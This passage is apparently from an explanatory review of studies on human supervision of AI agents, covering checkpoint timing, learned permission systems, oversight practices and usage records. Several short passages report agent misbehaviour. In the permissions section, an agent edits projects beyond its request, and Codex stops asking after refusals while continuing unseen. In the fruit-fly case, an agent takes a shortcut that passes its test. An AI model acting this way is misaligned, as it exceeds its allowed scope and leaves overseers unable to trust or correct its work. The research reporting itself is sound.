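where *c* is the time to confirm the work, *d* the time to inspect one step and *r* the time to redo one. The time to explain the correction is left out because it does not affect where the checks should go. The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task and lets every quantity vary from step to step. It works backward from the last step to find the schedule that takes the least time.

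If an agent makes an error at step 3 of a 12-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps. At ten seconds per step, that takes 100 seconds. If she checks after step 4, it redoes two steps in 20 seconds. If the error is at step 12, the agent redoes one step either way, and earlier checks only shorten her search for the mistake.

The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people with a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. Everyone did each kind of task once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made its error at the same point both times. Scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.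 Thirty-nine people preferred the scheduled checks and seven the single check at the end.

These savings apply to runs in which the agent made an error. In a run without one, checkpoints only add time. The researchers set the chance of success at 87.5 to 93 percent per step, so about a third of runs would be free of errors. Checkpoints would save less with a more reliable agent, although the model would also schedule fewer of them.

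The model also accounts only for time, but an email to the wrong person may do harm that redoing the task can't repair. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include factors besides time and require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems.

A more basic limitation is the model's assumption that the user will recognize an error when she reaches a checkpoint. Once she confirms the work, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and starts any later search after them, which can make a missed error harder to find. If the parent confirmed her agent's ticket prices without noticing that one was a guess, the search for a later problem would skip the step she needed to inspect.

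### Learning when to ask

Developers differ in how often they want coding agents to interrupt them. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 people who used coding agents, most of them very experienced programmers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig is a prototype coding agent that learns from a developer's earlier decisions when to consult them. It first separates firm limits from preferences. For example, a rule against changing files in a folder becomes a limit that software outside the language model enforces, while a preference for reusing existing code becomes advice that the program adds to the model's instructions when relevant. Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified each rule before saving it.

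For actions that no firm limit covers, Hedwig uses logistic regression, a statistical method that combines several measurements into a score between 0 and 1. Its 13 measurements include the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar ones. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig marked them for the developer to inspect afterward. It asked permission before taking any action that scored below 0.20. Horvitz's rule for asking or acting also used thresholds. Each approval or denial changes how much each measurement counts in Hedwig's score, so the same action may require permission at first and later go ahead without it.

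The language model can also ask its own questions. In the same demonstration, before editing anything, it asked whether a new function should follow the program's existing pattern or take a simpler form that broke with it. The developer chose the existing pattern. In the next session, Hedwig retrieved that answer and the model did not ask again. At the end of a session, Hedwig reports how many interruptions came from its rules and how many from the model, so the developer can tell which to adjust.

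Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real users. They trained the program on 20 made-up decisions from each, repeated three times. Hedwig then did two small programming tasks that required 11 changes to files. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive one about none.

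| | Hedwig | Claude Code with written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer: needed questions asked, out of 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cautious developer: needless questions | 2 | 0 |
| Permissive developer: needless questions | 4 | 0 |

Each result comes from a single run. The test shows that Hedwig's behavior changes with a developer's history, but not that real developers would catch more mistakes or find the interruptions better timed.

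Yan's experiment suggests a danger in learning from approvals. Participants approved many actions that nobody had requested, and a program trained on those decisions would learn to take such actions without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Hedwig has two partial safeguards. It records how carefully a developer reviews a change, which might help distinguish careful approvals from automatic ones. A developer can also withdraw Hedwig's freedom to act on one topic without erasing everything else it has learned.

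### What people do while they wait

The supervisor has to wait between the agent's questions. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, but they felt they were wasting time and found its trace hard to follow. Eleven sometimes turned to other work, which could occupy them for longer than they intended. They could not plan either activity well because they didn't know how long the wait would be.

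The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat. A second AI system follows the agent's work and lists choices the agent made that the user did not specify, and ideas she might want to explore. She can ask this second system questions and draft her next instruction in the panel. Sidecar cannot change the work, so she can think aloud without the agent acting on a half-formed idea.

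Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web applications, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. The typical wait was a little over a minute. People spent 35 percent of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13 percent with it. They also felt less distracted and more involved in the agent's work when they had Sidecar.

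Six participants said that Sidecar helped them discover an unwanted decision before the agent had finished. One of them, who was building a game, realized partway through that they wanted a different one. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen. People could interrupt the agent with or without Sidecar, so the difference was in what they noticed. Being able to interrupt an agent does little for people who don't notice a reason to do so.

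Participants noticed more but also had to work harder, and their median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some of this effort was welcome thinking about the task, but some went into working out what the suggestions meant. A designer with no coding background got questions about an algorithm when she wanted to know why the agent had chosen a particular font. Another participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared.

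Pu and colleagues did not report whether the finished videos and applications were better with Sidecar. They compared Sidecar only with no panel, so they can't separate the effect of listing decisions from the effect of having a second chat. Many participants looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code, which could make them more likely to miss any decision Sidecar didn't list.

### Several agents at once

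A person supervising several agents also has to notice when their results don't fit together. For example, one agent may choose a good flight and another a good theater ticket, but the flight lands after the show has started. The supervisor would have to compare the two agents' traces to see the problem.

OrchVis uses one agent to coordinate the others. After the user approves the goals, the coordinator assigns them to agents with suitable tools, and the screen shows progress toward each goal instead of a separate log for each agent. If two results conflict, the program marks the affected goals and pauses only the affected work. The user can then expand a panel that lists the agents involved and suggested repairs, with the likely progress, risk and cost of each repair.

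To find conflicts, the program checks results against conditions that it derived from the user's goals. Hard conditions are requirements and soft ones are preferences. It reports whether the goal has been met, together with a score:

*S* = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + *λ* × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions),

where *λ* sets how much preferences count.

The score alone could mislead users. Suppose a trip has four requirements and two preferences, and *λ* is 0.5. A plan that meets every requirement but neither preference scores 1, while a plan that fails one requirement but satisfies both preferences scores 0.75 + 0.5, or 1.25. A user who chose by score would pick the plan that doesn't work, so the separate report on whether the goal has been met is essential.

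The program also can't check a condition it never derived. If the traveler forgot to mention that she can't climb stairs, OrchVis could report that the agents had met every goal even though the hotel had no elevator. Because it shows less of each agent's work, she would also see fewer details that might remind her. Zhou plans user studies, which could measure how often this happens.

### Going back to one step

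Accepting or rejecting a whole result is a poor way to correct it when most of the work is good. If step 3 of 12 is wrong, accepting the result keeps the error, while rejecting it discards the two good steps before the error and perhaps some after it. A plain "no" also doesn't convey what needs to change, even when the user knows exactly, so the agent may repeat the mistake or abandon an approach that was nearly right.

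The interface in Zhou and colleagues' experiment lets users correct the agent more precisely. They can click any past action on a timeline to see what the agent's screen looked like, then mark the first wrong step, and the agent redoes the work from there. People could do this whether they checked at intervals or only at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the feature saves. In the earlier observations, people working on invoices downloaded the finished file on two occasions and fixed small errors by hand, which was easier than directing the agent to fix them.

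When a user goes back to a step, some of the later work may need to be repeated. Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that one error spoils everything after it. This is reasonable for a sequence of edits to the same image, but not for a shopping cart, where one wrong item needn't affect the next. OrchVis is designed to pause only the work that a conflict affects, which avoids needless repetition if it correctly identifies which tasks depend on which.

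A developer who denies an agent permission to run a command may object to that command, to running it now, or to the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users reject one action without rejecting the approach behind it. Yan suggests narrower approvals, such as letting an agent message one recipient freely while still requiring it to ask before messaging new recipients.

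For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an option to undo the action afterward. The user wouldn't have to make a decision each time, but would be protected only if they were watching or later noticed the result. For a payment or a public post, the agent would still have to stop and ask first.

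## How people supervise agents in use

In an experiment, the researchers decide when a participant sees a plan, a checkpoint or a permission request. At work, people decide for themselves how much of an agent's feedback to read and which controls to use. Interviewers can ask them why, but they reach few people, and those people may misremember. Surveys reach more people, but their questions are cruder. Companies that run agents can record what their customers do, but not what they were thinking. A case report can describe one failure in detail but can't show how common it is. Most of the evidence from these four sources is about software developers.

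### What developers can see

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and 12 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The interviewees were most confident about what an agent showed them, such as changed files, output and logs. They were less sure how it chose what to do, when it would ask permission and what happened to their data. One said they could not see what instructions an agent's "sub-agents" were following when it split up the work. Another had seen the agent's reasoning disappear from the screen once the final answer arrived.

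Survey respondents were more confident than interviewees that they understood agents. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, but 73 percent of respondents believed they understood fully. The difference may partly arise because interviewers can ask follow-up questions that expose gaps. Of the 115 respondents, 62.6 percent also doubted that agents were taking some of the actions they reported, so at least 41 people reported both full understanding and doubt. Someone can know how a system works and still distrust its reports of its actions, so the 73 percent figure doesn't mean that these people could always tell what their agents had done.

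Most respondents found out what an agent had done by checking. About 74 percent looked through its changes, 67 percent read its reasoning or logs, and 39 percent used another tool or agent. These checks help people see what an agent did, but are less useful for predicting what it will do. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected.

People don't always read an agent's reasoning in full. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 42.1 percent said they sometimes cut their reading short or skipped it because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. The survey combined these three reasons in one answer, so it's unclear which matters most, and "sometimes" could mean once a month or several times a day. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely turned "a user benefiting from AI" into "more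 of a maintainer of AI".

Even so, 57.9 percent wanted lasting records of what agents had done. People can leave a log unread until something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues concluded that tools should make important actions easier to find rather than simply show more.

### Granting and refusing permission

The survey also asked what makes people grant or refuse an agent's requests.

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 respondents |
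|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | The agent will only read | 98.1% |
| | The agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | The access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| | The respondent trusts the tool or its maker | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant | The agent wants to delete files | 69.2% |
| | The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
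| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator rights over the computer | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

People considered how much harm an action could do, whether they could undo it, and whether it made sense for the task. One interviewee preferred to delete things themselves and recalled an agent that had asked to delete the computer's whole C drive.

Permission systems usually restrict where an agent may act, which is only loosely related to whether an action fits the task. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not asked for.

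Refusing an agent's requests can also leave the supervisor knowing less about what it is doing. One developer turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Supervisors often want an agent to find another approach, but here the developer would also need to see what that approach was.

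Survey respondents gave inconsistent answers about how carefully they read requests, evidently because their answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked how they handled requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and about a fifth said they approved them by default. But 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

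Statements about what people would never allow may also be unreliable. In Yan's experiment on approval schemes, most people chose to be asked about access to private information rather than forbid it. However, they were not developers, and their choice was worded differently.

### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked a broader question: what developers do to keep agents on course from beginning to end. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four kinds of oversight:

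- **Limits set in advance.** One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Co-planning.** When the agent's plan kept missing the point, another developer wrote the central piece of code and gave it to the agent to build on.
- **Real-time monitoring.** One developer glanced over the agent's reasoning to see whether its actions matched.
- **Review afterwards.** One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues making decisions about the wider system relied on them to know how the code worked.

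The interviewers asked people what they did before, during and after an agent's run, so the list partly reflects those questions. Still, these developers put much of their effort in before the agent started, whereas supervision is often thought of as watching an agent and inspecting its output. Several said they did this early work to reduce review and repair later.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers broke work into small pieces that an agent finished quickly and that were easy to test. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This is a sensible way to save effort on small tasks, but the interviews can't show whether it works with an agent that runs for hours.

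Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer found that giving it the right information didn't fix its course, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. An agent like this is easy to interrupt but has little directability. Agents have changed a good deal since mid-2025. In Salerno and colleagues' survey a year later, 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but that answer doesn't show how many could redirect an agent and how many had to stop it.

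Some developers also had less control over their agents than they could have had. One used the agent's default mode and had never explored its settings. Another worked with an agent that a different team had set up and had no say in which model it used.

Review was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time finding out how the code worked just to make a very small change, something like a font size. The agent might also alter other things when it fixed one, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

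They reviewed more when the stakes were higher. The developer who struggled with the small change was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

### Shortcuts in review

Developers relied on four shortcuts to cope with the volume of code. They treated a good plan as evidence of good work and passing tests as evidence of correct code, and they assumed a quick look would reveal problems. In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent because they had little other basis for judging its work.

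Experiments give reasons to doubt the first two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents depart from their plans, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of the defects remained in code that had passed its checks. One developer in the interviews said that to trust tests, people must review the tests themselves and make sure they capture everything the designer wants. If they can do that, there is little need to read the code. But to write a complete set of tests, someone must think of every way the code could be wrong.

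The most troubling shortcut is trusting agents in unfamiliar areas, where supervisors are least able to catch mistakes. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and was more confident when they agreed. This check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

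Dhanorkar and colleagues think people settle for good-enough supervision because nobody can follow everything an agent does, not because they are lazy. The shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype, where a missed error wastes little time. But the researchers did not inspect the code, so they can't say how many errors the shortcuts let through, and the developers would not know about the ones they missed.

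### Right number, wrong method

At a computational biology laboratory, biologists and computer scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Data & Society researchers observed the team's work and described several cases in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Samir Passi worked on both *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interviews with developers, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

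In one task, an agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a small light was on and while it was off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed in both conditions and then average across the group. It produced a tidy file, and its figures were close enough to the right answer to pass the test. When the team reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be near the group's average.

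A supervisor can go wrong by judging only an agent's result or only its method. A scientist who checked only the figures would have approved them and might have used the same procedure on the next group of flies, where the chosen fly could be unusual. In the Magentic-UI experiments, people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

Another task shows how a well-chosen display can make checking quicker. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something is wrong with the data. This is the kind of pattern-based feedback Woods and Sarter wanted for pilots, but choosing the right graph requires knowing how flies walk.

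The graph does not reveal every error. For example, some programming languages number the first item in a list zero and others number it one. If an agent moves data between two such languages without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame, yet the program runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to specify in a request. A short request showed which assumptions the agent would make by itself, while a long one could include so much of the reasoning that the agent's success meant little. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short request, but the long one cost more to run.

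The scientists examined the agent's method because their job was to test it. A laboratory using the agent for its own research would have less reason to check how the agent arrived at a plausible figure. A handful of cases from one team also can't show how often agents take such shortcuts.

### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Data & Society's report argues that this puts a person in the loop without making sure that the person can do anything useful there. It divides effective oversight into four components:

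1. Knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
2. Observation of its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
3. Control over what it may do, including its tools and data.
4. Intervention in time to prevent or repair a failure.

Intervention depends on the other three. For example, a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. According to the report, developers still tend to concentrate on intervention, partly because a permission prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done.

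People who supervise agents can have a lot to observe. In one earlier study, researchers asked a system of five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, far longer than most people would spend on the question.

The report warns that a person in this position may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others had more power to prevent. It therefore assigns part of the responsibility to the companies that build agents and the organizations that adopt them. A builder could let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. An organization could decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or inspect its logs, and give those people time for this work.

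It is hard to dispute that people need knowledge and observation to intervene, and the case of the flies fits this argument. The remedies are less certain because the researchers did not test them. Magentic-UI's redesigned display linked results to evidence, but its users caught no more errors. Organizational remedies also do little for someone who uses an agent alone, such as the parent who asked about aquarium tickets.

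### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports what Claude Code's users did in late 2025 and early 2026, whereas developers' accounts describe what they remember doing. The program normally asks users to approve each action, but they can have it approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt a turn, the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

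| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at about 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a reason to.

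People interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would inform or correct the agent on about 3 percent of turns.

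The agent also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. A good question can spare the supervisor from noticing a problem unaided, but the records don't show how many questions were useful or how many more the agent should have asked.

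A second set of records covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In these sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). This is consistent with the interviews, in which developers put much of their effort into planning.

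The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A few long turns may raise that average, but it's easy to see why people skip some of the text.

Anthropic also had Claude rate how well each user understood the task, which is different from how well they could program. For example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a program must enforce.

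| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per request | 5 | 12 |
| Words written by the agent per request | 600 | 3,200 |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

Novices abandoned 19 percent of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Knowing the subject seems to help people rescue a task that is going badly. But Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user, so a person may look more expert in a session that happens to go well. "Verified success" required only one firm sign, such as passing tests, and faulty code can pass tests.

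### Less supervision or different supervision

Experienced users clearly supervise differently, but whether they supervise more depends on how the same figures are read. Anthropic emphasizes that they interrupt more often, while The Decoder, a technology news site, says in a heading that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because an increase from 5 to 9 percent is only four percentage points but 80 percent in relative terms.

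Counting interruptions per turn may also exaggerate the increase. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions and an experienced user's contain 12, the figures for novice and expert sessions. The new user would then interrupt once in every 100 actions and the experienced user once in about 133. Experienced users could therefore be interrupting a larger share of turns while stepping in less often for the amount of work done. This comparison is rough, because knowledge of a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

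The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each action. The figures also cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February, a user had to start about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have worked differently from other users even when they were new.

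Anthropic's records of other companies' agents suggest that people are less involved in more complex tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The drop is unsurprising, since approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but complex tasks also give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

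Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. But it can't tell from its records which way of supervising catches more errors. In Yan's experiment, approving each action blocked more overreach than setting rules in advance did. Anthropic's argument that a supervisor must be able to step in when it matters is stronger, but an interruption rate doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right times.

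Some people supervise less as they gain experience. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8 percent said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. This may be a good use of their time if the agent really is reliable at that kind of task. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skilled programmers caught more hidden defects than beginners, but that experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Together with Anthropic's ratings, this suggests that skill at the task matters more than experience with agents, though neither source can prove it.

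### What people say and what they do

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93 percent for the share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve. In a survey, nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully, and only a fifth said they approved by default. These results could both be true despite seeming to conflict, because a careful reader would also approve 93 percent of requests if only 7 percent deserved refusal. An approval rate shows that users are inattentive only when someone knows which requests were bad. Yan knew because he had written the requests, but a company that only counts its customers' approvals doesn't have that information.

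The figures on interruption also measure different things. The 69.2 percent is the share of people who say they interrupt or redirect agents, while Anthropic's 5 to 9 percent is the share of turns that are interrupted. Someone who interrupts an agent once a week is counted in the first figure but barely affects the second.

Discrepancies between what people say they do and what they actually do are clearer when researchers also observe them. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labeled as the work of a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall, and their behavior did not match their stated intentions. They also cite research in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down in code they knew well, even though the developers thought they were working faster. Those tools are now old, but there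 is no obvious reason why newer ones would make people better judges of their own work.

Because of privacy limits, Anthropic's staff could not read the sessions and relied on Claude to classify them. Salerno and colleagues had no logs from the people they questioned. With users' consent, researchers could combine questions with session logs, asking a developer why she approved a particular action and then checking whether she had opened the file it changed.
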